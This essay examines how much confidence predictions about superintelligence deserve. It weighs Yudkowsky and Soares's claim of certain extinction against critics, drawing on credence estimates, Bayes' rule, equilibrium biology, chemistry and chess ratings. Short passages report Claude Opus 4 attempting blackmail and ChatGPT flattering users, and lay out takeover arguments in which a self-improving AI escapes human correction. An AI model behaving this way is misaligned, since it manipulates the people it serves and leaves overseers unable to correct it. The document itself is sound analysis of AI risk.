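# Predicting the behaviour of AI systems that do not yet exist: how much confidence is warranted

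## What is being predicted, and why does it differ from an ordinary forecast?

Superintelligence means an AI much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning. No such system exists, but the largest AI companies say openly that they are trying to build one, and researchers and writers have tried to predict what would happen if one were built. Some hold that everyone on Earth would die, and that people can know this now. Others think nobody can be confident about a machine that nobody has seen and that engineers do not yet know how to make. Much of the disagreement is about AI, but a good part of it is about what entitles a person to be sure of an outcome when there are no earlier cases to learn from.

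The best-known statement of the confident view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with something like today's understanding of AI (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

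Yudkowsky and Soares divide questions about the future into easy calls and hard calls, and claim to foresee only the easy ones. In a passage quoted in Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, they observe that anyone can predict that a given lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will be drawn, or that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracing each molecule. They say the fate of humanity after superintelligence is an easy call, while when it will happen and how the AI would win are hard ones. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare themselves to Leo Szilard, the physicist who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have told the US government in 1939 that a bomb would be ready in six years.

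Quirk searched Yudkowsky and Soares's book for every use of "easy call". The predictions given that label include that a lottery ticket will lose, that any human will lose at chess to the program Stockfish, and that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. One of the predictions failed. Anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a ray of hope. These predictions have different kinds of support. A lottery's odds are printed in its rules, and predictions about heat rest on a theory that physicists have tested for two centuries. The prediction of extinction by AI has neither known odds nor a long-tested theory behind it, so calling it an "easy call" needs a separate justification.

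Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who work in AI themselves, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not justify its confidence. In the chapter explaining why an AI would end up with the wrong goals, the three found an 800-word dialogue between aliens, a series of vignettes about an imaginary company, and effectively no empirical research. They agree that demanding a real hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But they want a theory supported by evidence, and they complain that this one makes no predictions testable on present systems.

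### The spread of estimates

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. People who have thought about AI catastrophe for years have published credences that cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

The highest estimate here is Yudkowsky's. He told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that there was a 99.5 per cent chance of AI killing him, according to Roose's profile of Yudkowsky, which DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*. Because he gave the number in conversation, it should count for less than an estimate with written reasoning. Kraus repeats the number and calls such confidence premature.

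In an April 2021 report, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, split the path to catastrophe into steps, gave each a probability, and multiplied them to get about 5 per cent by 2070. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, he raised this to more than 10 per cent a year later. Soares read the original and agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he called that number "much too low".

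The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave an even lower estimate in his review of the book, putting extinction or permanent disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent. (An AI is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit what its makers and the people it affects want, and misaligned otherwise.) He added that even this figure was "totally fucking insane" as a risk to run. Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), described an online panic in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as millions of people learned that specialists put the odds of catastrophe at 10 per cent, 20 per cent or sometimes much more.

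Taking the middle of these figures would be a mistake because they estimate different things. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while Yudkowsky's has no date. The book's thesis is conditional on somebody building the AI in question, but the blogger's 2.6 per cent includes the chance that nobody ever does.

How much this matters is visible in the blogger's own arithmetic, which Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, sets out in a long rebuttal. There are five ways to escape, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have failed:

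- nobody ever builds such an AI (10 per cent);
- ordinary training turns out to make it aligned (70 per cent);
- researchers invent better methods that do the job (70 per cent);
- people catch the AI misbehaving, shut it down and hold off until they know how to align it (60 per cent);
- the AI is misaligned but cannot defeat humanity (20 per cent).

Catastrophe requires all five escapes to fail, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6 per cent. But the book's thesis assumes that someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. The first, third and fourth escapes are all ways this might not happen. Removing them leaves 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent. This is a rough calculation, since the last figure might change once the earlier ones are removed. Even so, the same person's beliefs about AI give either 2.6 or 24 per cent, depending on which question he answers.

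Harms distrusts the multiplication. Anyone who lists enough stages and gives each a middling probability can make almost any event look unlikely. The same method can also make an event look likely. If humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year of the next century, the probability of extinction over the century is 63 per cent. He also insists that the book argues for a claim about the world and does not tell readers to hold it with more than 90 per cent confidence. He thinks a reader who finishes one introductory book as pessimistic as its authors has probably made an error. That view of readers is sensible, but it is in some tension with the phrase "easy call", which is a statement about confidence.

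People also often defend a weaker claim in place of the strong one. In the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one side argues that hardly anyone can be more than 90 per cent sure that every reassuring assumption holds, which leaves a double-digit chance of ruin. The other side responds that a 10 per cent chance of ruin "is not what EY&NS, or the book, is arguing for". Quirk doubts that an AI would certainly turn on its creators, but says that people should do the same thing whether the probability is 10, 50 or 90 per cent. That may be true, but whether the prediction is an easy call depends greatly on which probability is right.

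### Four questions that people run together

Predictions about superintelligence include whether anyone will build one, when, what goals it will have, and what those goals will lead to. Each of these predictions relies on a different kind of evidence.

On the first, Soares and Yudkowsky note in *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* that Microsoft, Amazon and Google each announced plans to spend between $75 billion and $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025, and they quote company leaders who name superintelligence as the aim. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and newer systems have since surpassed them. Companies also use AI systems to write software and operate other programs. None of this proves that superintelligence will arrive, but no known law of physics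 forbids it. Even Bentham's Bulldog, the most optimistic of the people above, gives only a 10 per cent chance that it never arrives, and that includes the possibility of a worldwide ban.

Timing is the question with the best data, because forecasters have made many dated predictions and some of the dates have passed. Their record is poor. If Anyone Builds It cites the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. Superforecasters, people with outstanding results in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3 per cent chance to an Olympiad gold by 2025. Forecasters should revise their estimates in response to news, but one who keeps revising in the same direction, and could have guessed as much, should have moved further the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that not knowing when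 such AI will arrive is no reason to think it is far away, which seems right.

The only direct observations that bear on a superintelligence's goals are of much weaker systems, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from them. Yudkowsky and Soares list episodes such as Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, attempting blackmail and ChatGPT flattering users excessively after an update. They take these as signs of alien drives under a helpful surface. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and flattery are thoroughly human, that such episodes are rare, and that the list therefore supports the opposite theory.

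There is hardly any data about what would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares reason from the speed of computer chips, the ease of copying software, and cases such as the Aztecs, who faced guns they had no concept of. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Kraus argues that tighter security at AI companies and biological laboratories would close off some routes to power, that cheaper AI models could monitor the dangerous ones, and that billions of other AI agents might exist by then, some of them on humanity's side. Both sides argue from analogy and general principle, and no experiment has yet shown which is right.

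There is less data for each successive question, and the easy call concerns the last two. Evidence on the first two, however plentiful, therefore lends the call very little support. For example, a person could be certain that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 and have no idea what it would do. The lack of data does not refute the call, since theory can sometimes support a prediction without it.

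Kraus adds that events before the first superhuman AI could change how companies build it. Job losses, scams or an attack with an AI-designed weapon might frighten governments into regulation, and each generation of AI might help make the next one safer. If companies did build AI differently as a result, the book's condition would no longer hold, and its prediction would not cover the outcome. Whether the easy call ever applies to the real world therefore depends on what happens in the years before superhuman AI, which is very hard to predict.

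### Rain tomorrow, and an event without precedent

A weather forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain has records of thousands of similar days and learns within a day whether it rained. The records provide a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened. If it rained on 12 of every 30 April days in earlier years, 40 per cent is a sound starting estimate for an April day before anyone considers the current weather. The quick results let anyone check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. One dry day after a 70 per cent forecast shows nothing about calibration, but rain should have fallen on about seven in ten of all the days given that forecast.

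There are no past cases of superintelligence on which to base a forecast. A forecaster could build a track record on other questions about AI, but skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to predicting the motives of a new kind of mind. We may also find out whether a forecast was right too late to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when it could, so a safety method has to work the first time it matters. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp and expect a long middle period in which engineers can notice problems and correct them.

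What can a person do without base rates and without a score? One can at least be strict about how evidence moves a belief. The rule for this is Bayes' rule, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose the kitchen light does not come on. Dead bulbs are, say, nine times as common as power cuts, so the odds of a power cut are 1 to 9. The fridge is also silent. It would always be silent in a power cut, but its motor rests half the time anyway, so the likelihood ratio is only 2. The odds become 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Then you see that the street is dark. If that happens in 90 per cent of power cuts and on 1 per cent of other evenings, the ratio is 90, and the odds rise to 180 to 9, or about 95 per cent. Both observations fitted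 the theory of a power cut, but the dark street was much stronger evidence because it would have been so surprising otherwise.

The same calculation shows how lopsided the feedback on forecasts about superintelligence would be. If someone built it and humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. If humanity survived, the result would favour a forecast of a 5 per cent chance of extinction over a forecast of 99.5 per cent by a factor of 190, because the first gave survival a probability of 0.95 and the second gave it 0.005. Survival would barely distinguish a forecast of 5 per cent from one of 2.6 per cent.

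Much of the argument over present-day chatbots is about a likelihood ratio, meaning how much more likely their friendly behaviour would be if their goals were good than if they were bad. Barnett and colleagues point to millions of daily conversations in which AI systems almost never turn out to be plotting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained these systems until they sounded friendly, so they would sound friendly whatever their goals were, and their friendliness is therefore not evidence of good goals. Barnett and colleagues find this reply too convenient. They compare it to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. They are right about the cookies, but the poisoning theory is absurd because its odds were very low before the cookies appeared, as we know from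 long experience with colleagues. We have no such experience with superintelligence, unless today's AI systems are similar enough to provide it.

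## When can an endpoint be predicted without the path?

An endpoint prediction is a claim about where a process ends that leaves open the steps and the timing. A path prediction is a claim about the steps, their order or their dates. Yudkowsky and Soares make an endpoint prediction about superintelligence and mostly decline to make path predictions. Scientists in several fields do the same, so it need not be an excuse, and philosophers of science have studied why it works in those fields.

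### Many histories, one outcome

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, described a kind of explanation that doesn't depend on a system's history. His example was the explanation that R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, gave in 1930 for why many species have about as many males as females. A biologist could try to explain one population's sex ratio by tracing its births and deaths over thousands of generations, but Fisher's explanation doesn't require those records.

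Fisher started from the fact that every animal in such a species has one father and one mother. Suppose a generation has 100 males and 200 females, and together they produce 600 young. The males then average six young each and the females three, so parents who had sons end up with twice as many grandchildren per child as parents who had daughters. If the tendency to have sons is heritable, it spreads, and males become more common. The advantage shrinks as the numbers even out and disappears at one to one. When males outnumber females, parents of daughters have the advantage. The ratio therefore moves towards one to one from either side, and a biologist can predict this endpoint without knowing where the ratio began.

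Sober, quoted in Rice's *Moving Beyond Causes* (2013), distinguishes causal explanations, which show how an event came about, from equilibrium explanations, which show that it would have happened "regardless of which of a variety of causal scenarios actually transpired".

Rice also disagrees with the philosopher Michael Strevens about a ball that rolls to the bottom of a basin. Strevens points out that even this explanation includes a fact about the ball's history, that it started somewhere on the basin's lip. Rice thinks the explanation is good because it leaves out the particular route. Strevens's point is the important one for a forecaster. She can predict where the ball will end up without knowing where on the lip it starts, as long as she knows that it starts on the lip and not on the floor beside the basin.

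The bottom of the basin is an attractor, a state that a process reaches from many different starting points. A one-to-one sex ratio is also an attractor, but only under certain assumptions. Mating has to be random, parents have to differ in their mix of sons and daughters, and selection has to be strong enough to outweigh chance. Sons and daughters also have to cost the same to raise. If a son costs C₁ and a daughter costs C₂, the share of males settles at

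C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

so if sons cost twice as much as daughters, only a third of the young will be male. Other assumptions matter just as much. In some parasitic wasps a brood hatches together and the brothers mate with their own sisters. Extra sons would only compete with each other, and mothers there produce mostly daughters.

The textbook chapter *What Is Evolutionary Theory?* describes models like Fisher's as having an if/then form. A biologist can use such a model to learn what will happen if its conditions hold, but can only learn how often they hold in nature by observation.

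This matters more for prediction than for explanation. Fisher already knew that equal numbers were common, so he had some reason to think that his conditions often held. A forecaster has no outcome to look at and must find other evidence for the conditions. This is sometimes possible, as when the biologist G. A. Parker calculated how long male dung flies should mate, an example Rice describes. Parker found that a male spends 156 minutes per cycle searching for females and guarding them, and that longer mating fertilises a larger share of the eggs, but with diminishing returns. From these measurements, he calculated that fertilisation per minute of the whole cycle should peak if mating lasts 41 minutes. Real flies average 36. Parker came that close without knowing how the flies had evolved, but he had measured existing flies in detail.

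### Endpoints that are easier than their paths

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives an everyday example of why predictions need not get worse as they look further ahead. It may be very hard to predict where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to predict that she will have arrived after five hours, because we know where she is going. Chemistry and physics also have cases where the endpoint is predictable, even though nobody is aiming for it.

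Suppose a molecule has two forms, A and B. Each minute 20 per cent of the A in a flask turns into B, and 5 per cent of the B turns back into A. If b is the share of B now, the share a minute later is

b + 0.2(1 − b) − 0.05b = 0.2 + 0.75b

The share of B stops changing at 0.8, where equal amounts of A and B turn into each other. From any other share, the distance to 0.8 shrinks by a quarter every minute. A flask of pure A starts 80 percentage points away and is about a quarter of a point away after 20 minutes. A flask of pure B is even closer by then.

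This endpoint is easier to predict than the path because it depends on fewer facts. A chemist needs only the ratio of the two rates, which is four to one, to find it. She also needs the rates themselves and the starting mixture to find the share after three minutes, and she would need far more than anyone could measure to say which molecules will have changed by then.

Radioactive decay is easy to predict in the long run for another reason: it is irreversible, and an atom's chance of decaying does not fall the longer it survives. An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of decaying in the next minute, even if it has already lasted fifty-nine. Nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the probability that it survives an hour is 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

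A constant yearly risk of an irreversible event works the same way. In Harms's example, a 1 per cent risk each year gives a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, over a century. This is like the decay of an atom with a half-life of 69 years. A century is only about one and a half half-lives, compared with sixty in the hour example, so the event is likely but far from certain. The probability would take about 458 years to reach 99 per cent.

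### Processes that lose their endpoint

The last calculation depends heavily on the risk being constant. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves at the end of every decade, the total risk never passes about 18 per cent. If it declines smoothly at the same pace, the total is 13 or 14 per cent. The table compares three risks that look identical in the first decade.

| A yearly risk of 1 per cent that then | Total after 40 years (per cent) | Total after 100 years (per cent) | Total with no time limit (per cent) |
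|---|---|---|---|
| halves every decade | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| stays the same | 33 | 63 | 100 |
| doubles every decade | 79 | over 99.9 | 100 |

In the first row, the yearly risk is never zero, but it falls so fast that the disaster probably never happens. This is a counterexample to the argument people sometimes make that a disaster with any yearly risk must happen eventually. To predict the endpoint, a forecaster has to know whether the risk will fall and how quickly, which is a question about the path.

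Some processes reliably settle on a value, but one that nobody could have predicted beforehand. The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats. The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance that both are blue is also one third, so the chance of drawing one of each is one third too. The possible totals remain equally likely as the urn fills, so when it holds 100 balls, every number of red balls from 1 to 99 has the same chance.

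The share of red eventually settles. Once there are a thousand balls, the next one can shift the share by at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the share can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws have the most influence. If the first ball drawn is red, the chance that red ends up in the majority is 3/4. If the first three are red, the chance is 15/16. Mathematicians and economists call such a process path-dependent, because its final state depends on what happened along the way.

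In Fisher's population, whichever sex is rarer has the advantage, which pulls the sex ratio back. In the urn, the more common colour is more likely to gain the next ball, and nothing pulls its share towards one half. Knowing only that both processes "reach an equilibrium" is therefore not enough to tell whether the endpoint can be predicted without the path.

In other systems, small differences grow until they dominate the outcome. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three disks on a flat, frictionless table. If the ball is off its expected course by a small distance d, it hits the disk where the surface is angled differently by at least d/R, where R is the disk's radius. The bounce doubles that angle, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap L to the next disk, the error is at least 2L/R times as large as before. With disks of radius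 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

An error in the ball's starting position grows fivefold with every bounce, whereas differences between starting points in the flask shrank every minute. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by a factor of about 244 million. An error the width of an atom becomes 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk, so the ball might miss the disk. Heninger argues that a superintelligence would face the same limit, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than to within an atom's width.

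Whether pinball is predictable depends on what one is trying to predict. Nobody can predict the thirteenth bounce, but the ball will eventually fall through the gap between the flippers, because a real table slopes towards the player. Predictability also depends on who is playing. According to Heninger, professionals keep the ball in play by catching it with the flippers and aiming for ramps, where its motion is not chaotic.

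### What has to be true

These cases suggest five conditions for predicting an endpoint without its path.

- An attractor exists. The flask has one at 80 per cent of B. The urn has no particular share to which it returns, so knowing that it will settle is little help.
- The plausible starting points lead to it. A ball that starts outside the basin will not roll into it, and a population of wasps that mate with their siblings will not follow Fisher's rule.
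- There is time to reach it. The philosophy paper *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* uses the example of coffee at the temperature of the office around it, which has got there because it has been standing for hours. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, but the change is so slow that no jeweller worries about it.
- Nobody diverts the process. The flask will not settle at 80 per cent if someone heats it and changes the rates. Climate forecasts depend on this condition too, because people decide how much greenhouse gas to emit.
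- The description of the endpoint is coarse enough. A ball lost between the flippers is predictable, but its position after thirteen bounces is not.

The time condition can fail even when the outcome is mathematically certain. Suppose the risk of an event is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on. The event is certain to happen eventually, because the sum of these risks grows without limit. But the chance that it happens within the first century is only about 5 per cent, and that chance reaches 50 per cent only after roughly 10³⁰ years.

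Before the event, a forecaster needs evidence that each of the five conditions holds. The probability that all five hold is at most that of the least likely one. If a condition fails, the predicted outcome might still happen, but the forecaster needs another reason to expect it.

A coarse prediction is easier to get right because it rules out less, but this also makes it less informative. Bostrom notes that an estimated 99.9 per cent of all species that ever existed are already extinct, so "humanity will not last forever" is a safe endpoint prediction. But that prediction gives no reason to fear AI in particular.

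### What would the equilibrium be for AI?

Yudkowsky claims that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Matthew Barnett called this a cop-out in the discussion of MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy (MIRI 2024), because forecasting usually gets harder further into the future and he had seen no good reason for an exception. He also said that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of catastrophe this century above 80 per cent unless there was a global pause, whereas he put it below 20.

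His critics offered many exceptions. One pointed out that scientists can say something reasonable about the climate in 2100, although nobody can predict the weather two months ahead. Others cited chemical reactions, the radioactive atom and the history of flight. Leonardo da Vinci could guess from the example of birds that people would fly, long before anyone had a working design.

The climate example is weaker than it looks because it changes both the time horizon and the kind of quantity being predicted. The weather on a given day is a single event, while the climate is an average over many. Averages are easier to predict at any time horizon, so the example does not show that 2100 is easier to predict than 2040. One participant added that a forecast for 2100 almost always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and would be suspect without them. Warming builds up over time, so a model that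 gave a figure only for 2100 would not explain how the heat accumulated. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month, even if she does not know other details, such as its colour.

Another participant replied with the example of the Gulf Stream, which on one projection would collapse before 2095, most likely around the middle of the century. On those figures, one could be over 95 per cent sure that it would be gone in 2100, but only about 60 per cent sure that it would still be there in 2040. Climate scientists dispute such dates, but the reasoning is sound. If an irreversible event is very likely to happen but its date is uncertain, the distant future is easier to predict than the years in between. The forecast still implies a probability for 2040, but a less confident one.

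If an AI catastrophe would approach gradually, as with warming, the theory that predicts it should also imply something about the years before it, and people can reasonably ask for those predictions. If it would come suddenly, as with the decay of an atom, there may be no warning, since an atom about to decay looks the same as any other. But physicists know an atom's half-life because they have watched huge numbers of identical atoms decay. There is only one humanity, and we have no comparable data for estimating its risk from superintelligence.

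Barnett accepted that an endpoint is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. In chemistry, he said, there are strong theoretical and empirical reasons to expect a reaction to settle into an equilibrium. But he had seen no compelling argument that AI would lead to a specific, easily predicted state that hardly depended on how people developed it. Even if there were such a state, he wanted further evidence that all humans would die in it.

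These are two separate questions, and the first has a partial answer. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop. If one line of research is neglected, another may reach the same capability, or general progress may make the neglected route easy. Many paths therefore lead to the same endpoint. The conjecture could be false, for instance if some possible technology is too hard to develop even with unlimited time. But it gives a good reason to expect superintelligence eventually, since human brains show that intelligence is possible and nobody has found a reason to think evolution reached the maximum. The flight example supports the same conclusion. Barnett said that he did not object to the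 claims that superintelligence is possible or that it could be dangerous.

However, the conjecture covers only capabilities, while the easy call is about what happens to people. Bostrom writes that the results of obtaining all those capabilities may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and cultures, individual choices, and chance. Leonardo guessed correctly about flight, but he could not have inferred from this whether aircraft would carry holidaymakers or bombs.

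So the AI claim needs a second attractor that begins where the first ends. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one. They think it makes little difference which company builds superintelligence or what method the AI uses against us, because everyone dies regardless. Part of their argument is that an AI built to solve problems would have reason to keep improving its own abilities, and that once it was far ahead, people could no longer change its course, just as a weak chess player cannot recover against a strong program.

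If all of that is right, the world after superintelligence would be stable, in the sense that nobody could overturn it. But a superintelligence that cared about people would be equally hard to overturn, because it too would have reason to improve itself and to stop rivals from interfering with what it valued. There would then be at least two stable end states, one with living humans and one without. Which one the world ended up in would depend on the AI's goals when it became too powerful to correct, and those goals would come from how its makers had built and trained it. The outcome is therefore path-dependent, as in the urn, and the steps leading to it matter more the harder it is to change.

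Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI built with anything like current techniques will almost always start on the wrong side of the ridge. If they are right, we can predict the endpoint without knowing the actual starting point, because all the plausible ones lead to the same place. But this is a claim about what training does to an AI's goals, so it needs its own evidence or theory, and examples from chemistry cannot supply either. Barnett's objection seems to me correct as far as it goes. The fact that some endpoints are easy to predict shows only that this one could be.

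Barnett also questioned whether there would be two sides. Talk of an AI "winning" treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another, with opposed aims. There might instead be many AIs with different aims, or systems that do not pursue long-term aims of their own. An AI could also "win" by acquiring more resources than people have, without killing anyone. An argument that AI will end up more powerful than humanity is compatible with several of these final states, so it is not enough to predict extinction.

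In *The future of humanity*, Bostrom imagines a technological civilisation spreading out from Earth at a large fraction of the speed of light. From outside, it might look like a simple, steadily growing sphere, but the kinds of lives inside it, if any, would depend on initial conditions and on how the process unfolded. One of Barnett's critics similarly expected agents of some kind to transform most of the universe eventually, but did not know whether they would be humans, aligned AIs or misaligned ones. The prediction that "everyone will be dead" needs more support than the coarser prediction that "something far more intelligent than us will reshape the world", because it specifies what happens inside the sphere.

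The remaining conditions are less of a problem for the confident view. Time is not a serious obstacle, since a superintelligence would presumably act faster than diamond turns into graphite. A treaty that prevented anyone from building the AI would divert the process, but it would not count against the prediction, which is conditional on somebody building it. Chemists also make their predictions conditional when they specify a sealed flask at a fixed temperature. One participant in the exchange doubted even the climate forecasts for 2100, because fusion power, geoengineering or AI itself might divert the process before then.

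None of this supports optimism by default. Someone who knows only that the mix of colours in an urn will settle should give red an even chance of a majority, and should not call a red majority unlikely just because nobody has proved it inevitable. Similarly, if the outcome of superintelligence is path-dependent and we know little about the path, we have reason to avoid credences near 0 as well as near 1. Barnett's figure of less than 20 per cent therefore needs separate support. He bases it mainly on the record of earlier technologies, which did not cause human extinction, so he has to argue that superintelligence is relevantly similar to them.

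## Can we foresee what a smarter agent will achieve without foreseeing what it will do?

Unlike the flask and the radioactive atom, Bostrom's traveller reaches her endpoint because she is trying to, and if one road were closed she would find another. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote two short essays about predicting outcomes from an agent's goals, and he has relied on such predictions since.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town and took different roads. He contrasts this with a coin that turns over once a minute. Anyone can work out which face will show after a hundred minutes without going through each step, but the same rule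 also gives the face after 37 minutes, whereas what Yudkowsky knows about his friend doesn't let him predict the turns along the way.

His other example is Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. If he had to guess the next move of either, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief that a game between the two will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. This is still a real prediction, because a draw or a loss would count against it.

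### Surprising moves and random moves

A player who moved at random would also be unpredictable, but nobody would expect her to win. In the companion essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky says that the unpredictability of intelligence is nothing like noise. He describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", a line Yampolskiy (2019) quotes in *Unpredictability of AI*.

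The online encyclopedia article *Vingean uncertainty*, from Arbital, explains the difference between predicting an agent's actions and predicting their outcome with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game. Someone with no idea what Deep Blue will play can give each move a probability of 5 per cent, and those probabilities will be well calibrated, though not much use. A hypothetical program called RandomBlue picks each move at random, using the same probabilities that you would give to Deep Blue's moves in that position. On every turn, you have the same expectations about the next move for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

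Suppose that in each position you give a total probability of 5 per cent to moves that are really blunders, because you cannot see what is wrong with them. RandomBlue will then blunder about once in 20 moves, and over 40 moves the chance of at least one blunder is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent. Deep Blue does not share your blind spots, so when it plays a move that looks bad to you, it has most likely searched further and found the move to be good. A surprising move should therefore make you expect to lose sooner than you thought if Deep Blue plays it, and to win sooner if RandomBlue does.

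Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what its actions will achieve. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. Vinge came to think that once such minds existed, the world would pass beyond human understanding. According to Arbital, we could not predict such a mind's exact actions, but we are not "epistemically helpless" and can still know something about it.

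Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a proof that a superintelligence's actions are unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts its definition. The proof shows only that people cannot consistently predict a smarter agent's decisions by their own reasoning. An amateur can often predict that a chess engine will recapture a queen, and anyone with a copy of the engine can predict all its moves by running it. Yampolskiy allows that people's own predictions might still be better than chance. He also discusses things that stay predictable however smart the agent is. For example, no amount of intelligence would let it turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

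His conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible does not follow from the proof, because the passenger may be perfectly safe even though she cannot predict a single turn on the way to the airport.

### What the prediction rests on

Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. The starting position also matters, since even the best driver can't get him to an airport an hour away for a flight that leaves in ten minutes. So the inference needs a known goal, known rules or surroundings, a sufficient margin of skill, and a position from which skill can succeed.

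Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that there is anything remarkable about foreseeing an outcome without foreseeing the steps to it. One pointed out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path and still ends up in the hole. Others replied that someone with the right probabilities for every bounce could calculate that the ball will end up in the hole, whereas RandomBlue shows that probabilities for each of Deep Blue's moves are not enough to predict who wins. Also, unlike water, which never flows uphill in order to flow further down later, a driver will head away from the airport for a while to reach a faster road.

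Another reader's example was a thermostat set to 20°C. He could predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating would come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The inference works for any system, intelligent or not, that keeps taking whatever action brings the result closer.

Chess players measure the margin of skill with Elo ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, and the weaker player's expected score per game is

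expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. Equal players expect half a point each. One estimate puts the engine Stockfish 14 at 3549, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, at 2853. The gap is about 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, and Carlsen's expected score is therefore 1/57, or a little under 2 per cent.

An online essay, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, uses a newer engine rating of 3700 and the human record of 2882, a gap of 818 points that gives the human champion an expected score below 1 per cent. The essay adds that even this score would almost certainly come from draws, so the champion's chance of winning is lower still. These figures are not direct measurements, because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines and the formula is crude for gaps this wide, but nobody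 doubts that the engine would win.

The same essay describes a weakness in Stockfish. In some blocked positions, called fortresses, the side with more pieces has no way to make progress. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for the side with more pieces. The engine still beats every human, so an advantage in skill can be decisive even when the play is imperfect. But no amount of skill can win a fortress, which is why the starting position has to be one of the prediction's conditions.

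### How many pieces is skill worth?

In an odds game, the stronger side starts with pieces missing. Against Stockfish 14, an amateur rated about 1100 should score roughly one point in 1.3 million games. But when the engine started without its queen, one such amateur won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the amateur scored about even. With only a rook missing, the amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

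Stockfish's developers did not design it for games against an opponent with an extra queen, so its results in them do not show that an extra queen is enough to beat any engine. Volunteers have since adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play such games. Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, describes the method in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. The volunteers take a strong network and train it on 100,000 to 500,000 further games, in which one side plays with a piece missing against a network that imitates human players. The bot can then look for moves that humans are likely to answer badly.

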